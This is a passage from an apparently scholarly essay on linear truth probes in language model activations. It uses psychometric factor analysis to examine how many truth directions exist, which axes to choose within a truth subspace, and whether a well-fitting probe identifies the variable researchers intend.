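Suppose that after a projection, 90% of true statements score +1 and 10% score −9, while 90% of false statements score −1 and 10% score +9. Both classes average 0, as the theorem requires, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of statements correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. A fully trained logistic regression on the same data would still give every statement the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A search that uses a non-convex loss, as CCS does, is not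 guaranteed to fail in this way.

### How many mean differences can several datasets have?

Researchers often combine several datasets, and truth may shift the activations differently in each. Suppose there are D datasets, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. Each dataset has its own mean difference, and these D vectors, δ₁ to δ_D, span at most D dimensions. Deleting that span makes the class means equal within every dataset and in any mixture of them. After that, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction on any of the datasets.

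This limits what a long list of directions can show. If a search on ten datasets returns twenty perpendicular directions, those datasets still contain at most ten linearly independent mean differences. Ying and colleagues used a version of INLP that removes shared directions before specific ones. For statements that are true by definition, their procedure collected five directions from all domains, three and then six from smaller groups of domains, and four from definitional statements alone. The total is eighteen perpendicular directions for a single domain, which has only one mean difference.

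The ceiling limits what researchers can find with the data, not what the model contains. Adding a dataset can raise it, and merging two datasets that should be kept separate can lower it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the mean differences for affirmative and negated statements. If the two vectors are equally long, deleting the mean difference of the combined data would leave 71% of the squared length of each. Linear probes trained on the mixture would then fail, while probes trained only on affirmative statements could still work well.

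Ying and colleagues found something similar when they used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, but probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data. So the mean differences are not all parallel, but they could still be close to parallel. If two had a cosine of 0.9, erasing one would leave 19% of the squared length of the other. With equal noise in all directions, a separation of 10 would shrink to 4.4, which is still enough for nearly perfect classification.

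### Erasing the label does not prove there is one variable

Even if one variable can look like many, a successful single projection does not prove that there is only one, because the theorem holds for any true/false label, however many variables underlie it.

Suppose two variables, a and b, each take the value +1 or −1. For instance, a might indicate whether a statement agrees with reference works the model has read, and b whether it agrees with what people usually say. Each variable matches a human annotator's label 90% of the time, and their mismatches are independent. The activation is h = (a, b).

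Both a and b average 0.8 among statements labelled true and −0.8 among those labelled false. The mean difference therefore points along (1, 1), and by symmetry so does the best probe. Deleting this direction leaves only a − b, which has the same distribution for both labels. Even a nonlinear probe can't recover the label from it, so INLP stops after one round.

Yet both variables are still there. They disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of statements, and on those statements a − b gives the value of each. The number of directions is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of variables. It was too high in the earlier example, with two directions for one variable, and it is too low here, with one direction for two variables.

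Accuracy wouldn't reveal the second variable either. Each variable alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy. Adding them gives the correct answer when both match the label (81% of statements) and a tie when they disagree (18%). If a coin toss settles the ties, the sum is still 90% accurate. To find the second variable, a researcher would have to look at the statements on which the two variables disagree.

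Information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel et al. had warned that gender might be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among nurses. He et al. found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. By analogy, even if overall accuracy is 50% after erasing truth, a classifier might still detect truth within a single topic.

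### A null test for the number of directions

Psychologists faced a similar problem when deciding how many factors to extract from a set of test scores. They usually start with a list of eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive axis captures, in units of one test's variance. Even unrelated tests produce some large eigenvalues by chance. With 20 unrelated tests and 100 people, the largest is typically close to 2, so the first axis captures about as much variance as two tests even though the tests have no factor in common.

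In 1965, John Horn proposed parallel analysis as a remedy. The researcher generates random data with the same number of people and tests as the real data, computes the eigenvalues of both, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue in the real data exceeds the corresponding one in the random data. Researchers still use the method to compare language models by their scores. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for example, applies it to the strengths of 12 models in 50 games. The first factor explained 38% of the variance, only five points above the 33% that pure noise reached in one simulation out of twenty. *GENSTRAT* compared the second factor with simulated data that contained exactly one factor.

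That last step suggests how to test a count of truth directions:

1. Run the perpendicular search on the real activations with a fixed stopping rule, and record how many directions beat chance on new statements.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search many times. This shows how many directions the procedure finds when there is nothing to find.
3. Simulate activations with a single truth variable, using the real mean difference and the real covariance within each class, and repeat the search again. This shows how many directions one variable produces in noise of this shape.

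If the real count falls within the range from step 3, it is not evidence for a second variable. Outperforming the shuffled labels in step 2 would show only that the activations contain some linear information about truth.

The comparison in step 3 is demanding because, with discriminant probes, every direction in the search depends only on δ and Σ. One simulated variable with the same δ and Σ will therefore produce as many directions as the real data, apart from sampling error, however many variables the model contains. The number of directions these probes find in a dataset can never be evidence of more than one variable.

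Two changes would give the test more power. The first is to keep the real noise instead of assuming it is Gaussian. The researcher subtracts the class mean from each activation, assigns new labels at random, and adds half the mean difference for "true" or subtracts it for "false". A search with logistic regression could then detect differences that don't appear in the means and covariances. The second is to simulate several datasets, each with its own noise but the same mean difference. A higher count in the real data would then suggest that truth shifts the activations differently in different datasets, though this could still reflect wording or topic instead of a second truth variable.

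Nobody appears to have published this test for truth directions, although several studies have used parts of it. Vicidomini repeated his whole analysis 200 times, including the choice of the best layer, randomly swapping "true" and "false" within each pair. The average AUROC was 0.588, which is above 0.5 because the best of 29 layers looks good by chance, but far below the 0.938 he got with the real labels. His test supports the existence of one direction but doesn't address how many there are. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) uses shuffled labels both to test its probes and to obtain control directions for deletion.

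Other work shows two ways such a test could go wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studied whether particular directions influence a model's answers, and its shuffled training set had many more distinct pairs of answer options than the real one. For truth datasets, swapping labels within matched pairs would avoid part of this problem. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffled labels produce a much wider range of results in layers where a few directions hold most of the variance. A threshold from one layer may therefore be wrong for another.

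Jin and colleagues came closest to step 3 by running a perpendicular search on simulated data with a known number of variables. But they chose the noise and mixing themselves. Applying the test to truth directions would require the covariance of a real model's activations on true and false statements.

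## Which axes of a truth subspace are the right ones?

Researchers who know how many dimensions a truth subspace has still have to choose axes within it. The choice matters because they usually give the axes names, such as "general truth" and "polarity". Psychologists call this the rotation problem and have argued about it since the 1930s.

### Different axes, same data

In the common factor model, x = Λξ + ε, the factors ξ affect the test scores only through the product Λξ. If we take any invertible matrix T, replace the loadings Λ with ΛT and replace the factors ξ with T⁻¹ξ, the product stays the same:

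(ΛT)(T⁻¹ξ) = Λξ

The predicted scores and the correlations between tests also stay the same, so the two versions fit equally well, however many people take the tests. *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* compares this freedom to choose axes to latitude and longitude. We could rotate both sets of lines and locate any place just as precisely.

Here are three sets of loadings for four school tests. Each pair of numbers gives the loadings on the first and second factor.

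| Factors | Algebra and geometry | Vocabulary and reading | Correlation between factors | Cosine between loading columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, and a leaning towards maths over language | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.70, −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths ability and verbal ability, uncorrelated | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Maths ability and verbal ability, correlated | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 | 0.51 | 0 |

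Only the first of the three includes a general ability, but all three imply the same correlations: 0.65 between algebra and geometry, 0.65 between vocabulary and reading, and 0.33 between any maths test and any verbal test.

The last two columns of the table show that "orthogonal" has two meanings. Psychologists call factors orthogonal if people's scores on them are uncorrelated. Researchers who probe language models call directions orthogonal if they are perpendicular. A mean difference corresponds to a column of loadings, and loading columns can be perpendicular when the factors are correlated or far from perpendicular when they aren't. Perpendicular truth directions therefore don't imply uncorrelated variables.

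Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, summarised the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks with eight factors. They note that the data determine the loadings only up to rotation, so their method focuses on the subspace. But they name the eight axes, for example "Social & ethical judgment", and a different rotation could have led to different names. They say they use the word "skill" only descriptively, and the analysis doesn't support much more than that.

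### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Thurstone, who extended Spearman's model to several factors, proposed choosing the axes that make as many loadings as possible zero, a pattern he called simple structure. He required every test to have a zero loading on at least one factor, and preferred that only a few tests load on both factors of any pair. Spearman and many others objected to rotation because every choice of axes fits equally well. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes Thurstone, who was surprised that his plausible idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

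Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the result by eye. In 1958, Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula for the same purpose. It keeps the factors uncorrelated and maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. A column therefore scores highly if some of its loadings are large and the rest are close to zero.

In the school example, general ability and the leaning towards maths have a varimax score of zero, because each factor has the same squared loading on all four tests (0.49 for general ability and 0.16 for the leaning). The uncorrelated maths and verbal abilities have squared loadings of 0.605 and 0.045, which gives a score of 0.157, the highest that any uncorrelated pair can reach. So varimax gives the lowest possible score to a factor that affects every test equally, even if it is real.

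The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* also warn that varimax can hide a general factor. They usually favour oblique rotations, which allow the factors to correlate, because psychological traits often do. If the traits are uncorrelated, an oblique rotation still returns uncorrelated factors. In the school example, the oblique solution has exact zeros, and general ability could again explain the correlation of 0.51 between maths and verbal ability.

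Oblique rotations still assume simple structure, and that assumption may be false. *Awareness Is Bliss* considers questionnaires on which some people tend to agree with every item, whatever its content. This tendency affects all the items, so each item loads on more than one factor. In the paper's example, a standard oblique rotation failed to recover the original factors and tended to separate the positive and negative poles of each trait. Negated sentences create a similar problem for identifying truth directions.

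### General truth, or one truth for each kind of sentence?

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained this by showing that true and false statements separate within a plane in several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. They described the plane with a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated, and a polarity-sensitive direction, along which the sides are reversed for negated statements.

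An idealised version needs only two numbers. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Each statement's activation is then

h = (t, t·p)

| Statement | t | t·p | Truth of affirmatives | Truth of negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
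| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The last two columns describe the same four points with axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions of the mean differences for affirmative and negated statements. We can therefore describe the plane as general truth plus polarity, or as truth of affirmatives plus truth of negations. "Polarity" is a slightly misleading name for t·p. "Association" would be better, because t·p is +1 exactly when the city and the country belong together.

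The two mean differences are perpendicular, and a probe along either performs at chance on the other kind of statement. However, the single direction (1, 0) separates both kinds and has a cosine of 0.71 with each mean difference, so these results don't show that the model has two unrelated notions of truth. If each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe along (1, 1) classifies 99.8% of affirmative statements correctly but only 50% of negated ones. The probe along (1, 0) classifies 97.7% of each kind correctly.

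A perpendicular search can return either description, depending on the order in which it removes directions. If a researcher first removes (1, 0), which works on both kinds of statement, (0, 1) remains and still separates true affirmative statements from false ones. The model then appears to have a general truth direction and a specialised one. If the researcher instead removes (1, 1) and then (1, −1), nothing remains, and the model appears to have two specialised directions and no general one. Ying and colleagues removed shared directions first, so their evidence that general and specialised truth directions coexist may partly reflect this order.

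The mix of statements also affects the axes. If 70% of the statements are affirmative, the mean difference of the combined data lies along (1, 0.4), 22 degrees from the general truth axis.

Real models are less symmetrical than this example. Vicidomini found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general truth direction, which is the sum of the two mean differences, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

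Vicidomini also applied his paired-sentence method to statements of both kinds, without using the polarity labels. The direction it returned had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with general truth. The method returns whichever direction has the largest differences, though he treats this result as an unsupervised recovery of the polarity direction. The cosine of −0.415 between his two mean differences implies that, if they are equally long, their difference is about 1.6 times as long as their sum. The method would therefore return the polarity direction even if the model used some other pair of axes.

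In a different layer, the same method might well return general truth. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, polarity explained about 38% and general truth about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers general truth dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

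If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two components, the cosine between the affirmative and negated mean differences is −0.62 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The two directions would then be about 128 degrees apart at layer 7 and perpendicular at layer 12, and the angle would keep shrinking in later layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could therefore mistake two directions that are perpendicular only temporarily for two independent notions of truth.

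These changes across layers are better evidence about the axes than how well the axes fit the data. If the axes are general truth and association, one quantity grows while the other fades. If each kind of sentence instead has its own truth axis, the two directions turn towards each other for no obvious reason. The first description is simpler, but the data don't rule out the second.

### Perpendicular in which units?

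The mean differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but this depends on the units of each coordinate. Doubling the second coordinate turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.6. If we also halve the next linear layer's weights on that coordinate, the network's outputs stay the same even though its truth directions are no longer perpendicular.

Real transformers allow a little less freedom to stretch coordinates, because most of them divide each activation by a measure of its overall size before the next linear step, and stretching one coordinate changes that size. But this is no reason to think that a right angle between two directions means the concepts are unrelated.

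Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector aᵢ, along which a feature shifts the activation, from the probe bᵢ that recovers the feature's value. For accurate recovery, bᵢ·aᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j. The vectors aᵢ and aⱼ don't have to be perpendicular, and Garg and colleagues prove that the vectors for different features can even be nearly parallel, as can their probes. This requires fairly long vectors, and it is impossible if all the vectors and probes have lengths close to 1 and recovery is nearly exact.

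Unlike the cosine between two directions, the product b·a doesn't depend on the units. In the original coordinates, the probe (1/2, 1/2) gives 1 for the affirmative direction (1, 1) and 0 for the negated direction (1, −1). After the stretch, the probe becomes (1/2, 1/4) and gives the same values for the stretched directions (1, 2) and (1, −2). But these products don't determine which axes are right, because any two axes in the plane have a matching pair of probes that recovers both coordinates exactly.

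### When the data can determine the axes

Rohe and Zeng argue that statisticians have misunderstood the rotation problem for nearly a century. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that every rotation fits equally well when the factors are Gaussian, and textbooks still repeat the result. But Gaussian variables are a special case because, by a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, they are the only independent variables whose joint distribution stays the same after every rotation.

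When independent factors aren't Gaussian, rotating them gives new factors that still reproduce the data but are generally no longer independent. If we assume that the true factors are independent, we can therefore use the shape of the data to find the axes.

Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to the factor scores as well as the loadings. They prove that with unlimited data it recovers independent, heavy-tailed factors, apart from their order and signs. The proof uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and variables with heavier tails have more. Mixing independent heavy-tailed variables brings the kurtosis closer to 3, so the unmixed factors are the axes with the most extreme scores.

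They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was indirectly checking whether the data could determine the axes. He also warned that when the points fill a circle evenly, the plot leaves us "unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

Other statisticians have examined the limits of this result. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that varimax fails unless the number of observations grows roughly with the square of the number of factors. Their guarantee also requires more observations as the kurtosis approaches 3. Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, point out that Rohe and Zeng's theorem covers only the best solution, but the usual algorithms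 can get stuck at a worse one. They propose a version that finds the axes one at a time and prove that it works under similar assumptions.

### Does truth meet the conditions?

In a typical probing dataset, half the statements are true and half are false. If true is coded as +1 and false as −1, the truth label has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

Han and Zhang's analysis shows what happens in such a case. For k independent factors with kurtosis κ, the average varimax score, leaving out a constant, is

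3k + (κ − 3)Σa⁴

Here Σa⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries in the matrix that relates the chosen axes to the correct ones. The sum reaches its maximum, k, when the two sets of axes match. The correct axes therefore have the highest score if κ is above 3 and the lowest if κ is below 3.

In the truth plane, t and t·p are independent if the dataset has equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements. Both have a kurtosis of 1. The axes along t and t·p score 3×2 − 2×2 = 2, while the axes for truth of affirmatives and truth of negations score 3×2 − 2×1 = 4, the maximum. Varimax will therefore return the wrong pair of axes if the model's variables are general truth and association.

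Minimising the score would return general truth and association, but a researcher would have to know in advance that the model's variables have low kurtosis. t and t·p are independent because of how the dataset was designed, so their independence does not show that they are the model's own variables. If only 10% of the statements were negated, t and t·p would have a correlation of 0.8, and a method that required uncorrelated factors could not return them. Psychologists make this argument for oblique rotation, which allows factors to be correlated.

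Ordinary text might meet the kurtosis condition, because much of it makes no factual claim. A variable that is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 18. If half of the 1s were −1 instead, its kurtosis would be 20.

But general truth and association would still fail the independence condition, since both would be non-zero on exactly the same statements. If each statement is either affirmative or negated, truth of affirmatives and truth of negations would never both be non-zero. Apart from noise, varimax would therefore return those two axes whichever pair the model used, so finding them would not be evidence that the model has two notions of truth.

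### Claims about a subspace and claims about an axis

Some claims about a truth subspace are true whichever axes we choose. One is that the mean differences span a plane. Another is that no linear probe beats a constant prediction on the same data after researchers delete that plane. Two kinds of statement give only two mean differences, so finding a plane is not surprising. The result is more informative if mean differences from other kinds of statement fall in the same plane.

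Researchers can also measure how well a direction works as a probe. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on the general truth direction, and it detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex ones with 82%. These results show that the direction is useful, but they don't establish that it is a variable the model itself uses.

To claim that an axis corresponds to a separate variable, researchers need evidence that the two descriptions would predict differently, which an intervention could provide. Suppose a researcher pushes the activations along (0, 1) and then asks the model whether each statement is true. If the model uses general truth for its answers and association for something else, the answers should not change. If it uses a separate truth variable for each kind of sentence, its answers should move towards "true" for affirmative statements and towards "false" for negated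 ones. Even a clear result would not show exactly which variable the axis corresponds to, because different variables can satisfy the same factor model after its rotation is fixed.

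## Does a well-fitting model settle which variable lies behind a direction?

A factor model can fit perfectly, with its axes fixed and every loading known, and still not determine which variable the factor is. Psychologists call this factor indeterminacy. It is a separate problem from rotation, because it arises even with a single factor, when there are no axes to rotate. Testing more people wouldn't solve it, because, as Steiger points out in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, the problem exists for a whole population as well as for a sample. Similarly, finding a truth direction may not settle whether it reflects the variable researchers believe it does, such as the model's belief that a statement is true.

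### Two factors from the same four tests

Suppose that four tests each have a loading of 0.6 on a single factor g, and that the scores and g all have variance 1. The model has five unknowns for each pupil, g and the four test-specific parts, but the pupil's four scores give only four equations, which is too few to determine them.

The scores do allow a best guess, ĝ, which is a weighted sum of them. The share of g's variance that this guess predicts is the squared multiple correlation, ρ². If the test-specific parts are uncorrelated,

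ρ² = S/(1 + S)

where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests and λ is a test's loading. A loading of 0.6 contributes 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, so four tests give S = 2.25 and ρ² = 0.69.

The guess ĝ doesn't itself satisfy the model. Its variance is 0.69 instead of 1, and if we subtract 0.6ĝ from each score, the remainders correlate with ĝ. To get a variable that does satisfy the model, we have to add a free part τ:

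g₁ = ĝ + τ

Here τ can be any variable that is uncorrelated with the test scores and has variance 1 − ρ² = 0.31. A random number drawn for each pupil will do. The new variable g₁ has variance 1 and correlates at 0.6 with every test. Once we subtract 0.6g₁ from each score, the remainders are uncorrelated with g₁ and with each other. The model asks for nothing more. But reversing the free part gives a variable that meets the same conditions:

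g₂ = ĝ − τ

The covariance of g₁ and g₂ is the variance of ĝ minus the variance of τ, which is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1. Both variables have variance 1, so this is also their correlation, here 0.38. This is the lowest correlation two valid factors can have, because their free parts differ most when one is the negative of the other.

For a pupil with ĝ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, g₁ is 0.8 and g₂ is −0.2, so two valid factors put the same pupil on opposite sides of the average. The last column of the table shows how often this happens if all the variables are Gaussian.

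| Tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between valid factors | Pupils on opposite sides of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with loadings of 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Four with loadings of 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 37% |
| Algebra 0.9, geometry 0.8, vocabulary 0.7, reading 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 22% |
| Forty with loadings of 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 13% |

If ρ² is 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between two valid factors is zero. Peeters notes that the best guess then correlates at 0.71 with each of two uncorrelated factors. If ρ² is below 0.5, two valid factors can be negatively correlated.

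### From Wilson to Schönemann

Spearman summed up his work on g in *The Abilities of Man* in 1927. The mathematician Edwin Wilson reviewed the book the next year and pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g. *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) reports that Spearman replied in 1929 by appealing to an infinite domain of tests. Piaggio gave this appeal some mathematical support in the 1930s. He divided g into a determinate and an indeterminate part, as above, and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. In 1955, Guttman showed how to find the two most different factors that fit a given set of tests, which gives the 2ρ² − 1 formula.

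Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels*, found that psychologists largely forgot the early debate while models with several factors became popular, then repeated many of its arguments in the 1970s. Schönemann and Wang helped restart the debate in 1972. The critics worried mainly about interpretation, because psychologists usually work out what a factor means from its loadings, and g₁ and g₂ have identical loadings. Two researchers could therefore agree on every number in the model while talking about different variables.

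On the other side, McDonald argued in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy* (1974) that a factor is unobservable and "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view there is only one g, but psychologists can't calculate its exact values. Guttman's formula compares two candidates for g, and at most one can be right, so McDonald thought it was the wrong way to measure indeterminacy.

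### One hidden value or many valid factors?

In the 1980s, Bartholomew gave this position a Bayesian form. He treated g as a random variable and updated its distribution using the scores. For the pupil with ĝ = 0.3, the updated distribution has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so g lies between about −0.8 and 1.4 with 95% probability. On this view, indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty, and psychologists only need to report it.

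Maraun challenged this reading in 1996. He argued that the only criterion for calling a variable a common factor of some tests is that it satisfies the model's equations. Infinitely many variables do, so all of them are common factors. Anyone who speaks of one true value behind the scores has added the idea of a hidden cause, which the equations don't contain.

Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should measure the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. The best guess still violates the model's assumptions, and other ways of scoring the pupils can be almost as plausible yet give very different results.

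Which side is right depends on whether anything besides the equations identifies the variable. If four inaccurate bathroom scales measure a person's weight, Bartholomew's account is clearly correct, because weight has a definition that doesn't mention the scales. But if the equations are the only definition of g, Maraun's objection is hard to answer.

According to McDonald, a factor might be an omitted cause, which researchers could one day discover and measure separately, or a property that the test items share. He knew of no researcher who had claimed to find a variable that turned out to be the factor, let alone two rival ones. He also thinks psychologists don't work as if they were looking for a cause. When they lengthen an anxiety questionnaire, they write more items of the same kind and choose them by meaning. In practice, therefore, the domain from which the items come identifies the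 factor.

### Can more tests settle the matter?

Peeters proves a general version of Piaggio's result, in which the number of measured variables grows while the number of factors stays fixed. If the noise-weighted loadings stay above some minimum and each factor affects a constant share of the variables, then ρ² approaches 1 for every factor, and all valid versions of that factor converge. The variables don't have to be Gaussian.

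Weak loadings can still determine a factor closely if there are enough variables. A loading of 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to S. Forty such variables give a ρ² of 0.29, but 4,096 of them give 0.98, and the lowest correlation between valid factors is then 0.95. Peeters concludes that the model suits data with thousands of measurements better than it suits traditional questionnaires. If the model describes how the data arose and the factor scores are successful, Peeters thinks researchers are justified in treating the factor as real, even if they can't name it.

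Any finite number of tests leaves some indeterminacy unless one of them is free of noise. Steiger adds that psychologists who appeal to an infinite domain never define it without circularity. They assume that tests not yet written will share the factor of the existing ones, and if new tests don't fit, they can always say that those tests came from the wrong domain. Stanley Mulaik had suggested adding tests over a series of studies and checking that the factor persists, but Steiger replies that at each stage the factor is only as determinate as the current set of tests makes it. In his view, the problem disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land". His objection is fair when a psychologist has twelve tests, but it is weaker when thousands of measurements are already available.

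Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, identify a problem that remains even with infinitely many tests. Two different infinite series of additional tests can each fit a one-factor model together with the original tests, and each can determine its factor exactly, but the two factors can differ.

The four tests with loadings of 0.6 show how this can happen. Suppose two quantities, A and B, each correlate at 0.6 with every test and at 0.5 with each other, which is possible because 0.5 is above the minimum of 0.38. One psychologist adds thousands of tests of A, and another adds thousands of tests of B, all with loadings of 0.6. Each then has a one-factor model that fits perfectly and a factor that is almost fully determinate. The first psychologist's factor is A and the second's is B, although both started with the same four tests and kept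 the same loadings for them.

Neither would notice a problem until they pooled their data. If there were a single factor, a new test of A and a new test of B should correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but they would actually correlate at 0.18. Godfrey Thomson described a small version of this in 1934, in which either of two tests fits an existing set, but the set no longer fits when both are added.

McDonald later tried to imagine how this could happen with real questionnaires. One researcher might extend an anxiety scale with items such as "I feel anxious when I am alone", and another with items about feeling anxious in a crowd. Extraversion would then affect the two extensions in opposite directions. But McDonald conceded that analyzing the individual items would reveal extraversion as a second factor within either extension. He also couldn't say how to design a pair of questionnaires that would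 produce the most extreme disagreement. So the argument proves that a good fit and many tests don't determine the original factor, but it doesn't show that psychologists often run into the problem.

He advises defining the domain before writing the items and checking that it is large. A quiz on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, while one on Haydn's can have 104. Some attributes may have no suitable domain.

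### A probe score is a component, not a factor

A probe score is still determinate, because anyone who has h and w can calculate w·h exactly. Psychologists call such a weighted sum a component. Steiger writes that components "remain within the test space", while common factors must normally go beyond it. The best guess ĝ is a component, and g₁ and g₂ are factors because each includes a part that the scores don't determine.

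A researcher may say that a probe measures the model's belief, and that this belief shifts the activations along a direction λ, so that h = λb + ε. The belief b is then a factor. The probe score estimates b, but the equation alone doesn't determine what b is. Bartholomew would say that the model has one belief about each statement and the probe measures it with some error. Maraun would say that "the model's belief" doesn't yet refer to one particular variable, because many variables fit the equation.

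The free part of g could be anything in a pupil that the tests miss, and no one can inspect all of that, but a researcher can record every activation that a language model computes from a text. A random number that the researcher makes up for each statement satisfies the equations as τ, but it can't be part of what the model believes, because nothing the model computes depends on it. If b contains something that no linear probe on h can recover, that part must lie in a nonlinear function of h, in another layer or at another token. The alternative is that b is a description of how the model behaves across many prompts rather than a quantity in its computation.

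This rules out most of the arbitrary factors in the psychologists' argument, but it can still leave several candidates. The model may compute both whether a statement is true and whether most people would agree with it. McDonald's search for an omitted cause is at least feasible here, because researchers can change an activation and observe the effect. However, different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output.

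### Do thousands of coordinates remove the problem?

The answer depends on S, so Peeters's theorem doesn't settle the matter just because an activation has 4,096 coordinates, like a very long battery of tests. For activations, we can work out S from the performance of the best probe. If a truth variable takes the values +1 and −1, S is the square of that probe's separation (half the gap between the class means, in within-class standard deviations).

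The true/false label is one variable that fits the equation h = λb + ε. The table shows how far another variable could differ from the label and still fit, if the noise is Gaussian and half the statements are true.

| Separation | Accuracy | ρ² | Lowest correlation with the label, any values allowed | Lowest correlation with the label, only +1 and −1 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 |
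| 2 | 97.7% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The fourth column uses Guttman's formula, which requires only that the variances and correlations fit. The fifth also requires the variable to have two values and the same noise distribution as the label. At a separation of 2, any such variable must match the best probe's classification on 97.7% of statements, as the label does. It can therefore differ from the label on at most 4.6% of them, so its correlation with the label is at least 0.91. A model's belief might well come in degrees, and then rival variables could correlate much less with the label even at an accuracy of 97.7%.

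Extra coordinates don't necessarily raise S. Suppose that every coordinate equals 0.6t + 0.4c plus independent noise, where t is truth and c is an unrelated variable with variance 1, such as how familiar the names in the statement are. Averaging thousands of coordinates removes the noise but leaves 0.6t + 0.4c. S can't exceed (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 however many coordinates there are, so 4,096 coordinates determine truth no better than four school tests determined g.

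This example violates one of Peeters's conditions, because the shared noise makes the weighted loadings shrink towards zero as coordinates are added. Without labels, a factor analyst would not notice the problem, because a single factor would fit the data and the coordinates would determine it almost perfectly. But that factor would be the mixture of t and c.

In a real model, c would affect some coordinates more than others, and a probe could use those differences to subtract it, as the discriminant direction does. This is presumably why probes can reach an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements from the same dataset. For such data, the psychologists' form of indeterminacy may be very small. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that the number of factors stays fixed and is less than half the number of measured variables, and nobody knows how many separate quantities an activation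 holds.

### What the choice of statements does

In the analogy, coordinates correspond to tests and statements to pupils. Mulaik and McDonald's argument is about adding tests, but researchers who study truth directions usually keep the same coordinates and add statements, which can change the answer even more.

Suppose two researchers start with the same affirmative statements about cities. Truth and association coincide on all of them, so a nearly perfect probe makes the factor almost fully determinate, with ρ² close to 1. Both researchers then add negated statements, which one labels by truth and the other by association. "Paris is not in Japan" therefore counts as positive for the first researcher and negative for the second.

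In the earlier idealised plane, where h = (t, t·p), the first researcher finds the direction (1, 0) and the second finds (0, 1), and both probes work almost perfectly. Noise aside, their scores agree on every affirmative statement and have opposite signs on every negated one. If half the statements are negated, the two scores are uncorrelated.

Guttman's formula doesn't reveal this problem. When ρ² is close to 1 on the affirmative statements, any two valid factors must have a correlation close to 1 on those statements. But this bound applies only to the population of statements on which the researcher measured ρ². Adding more coordinates, or thousands more statements from the same template, can't help, because two variables with the same value on every statement in the data fit equally well.

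Researchers need different statements to separate truth from each rival variable. Negations separate it from association, and common misconceptions separate it from what most people believe. Separating truth from the model's own belief requires statements that the model gets wrong, which are rare in a dataset of well-known facts.

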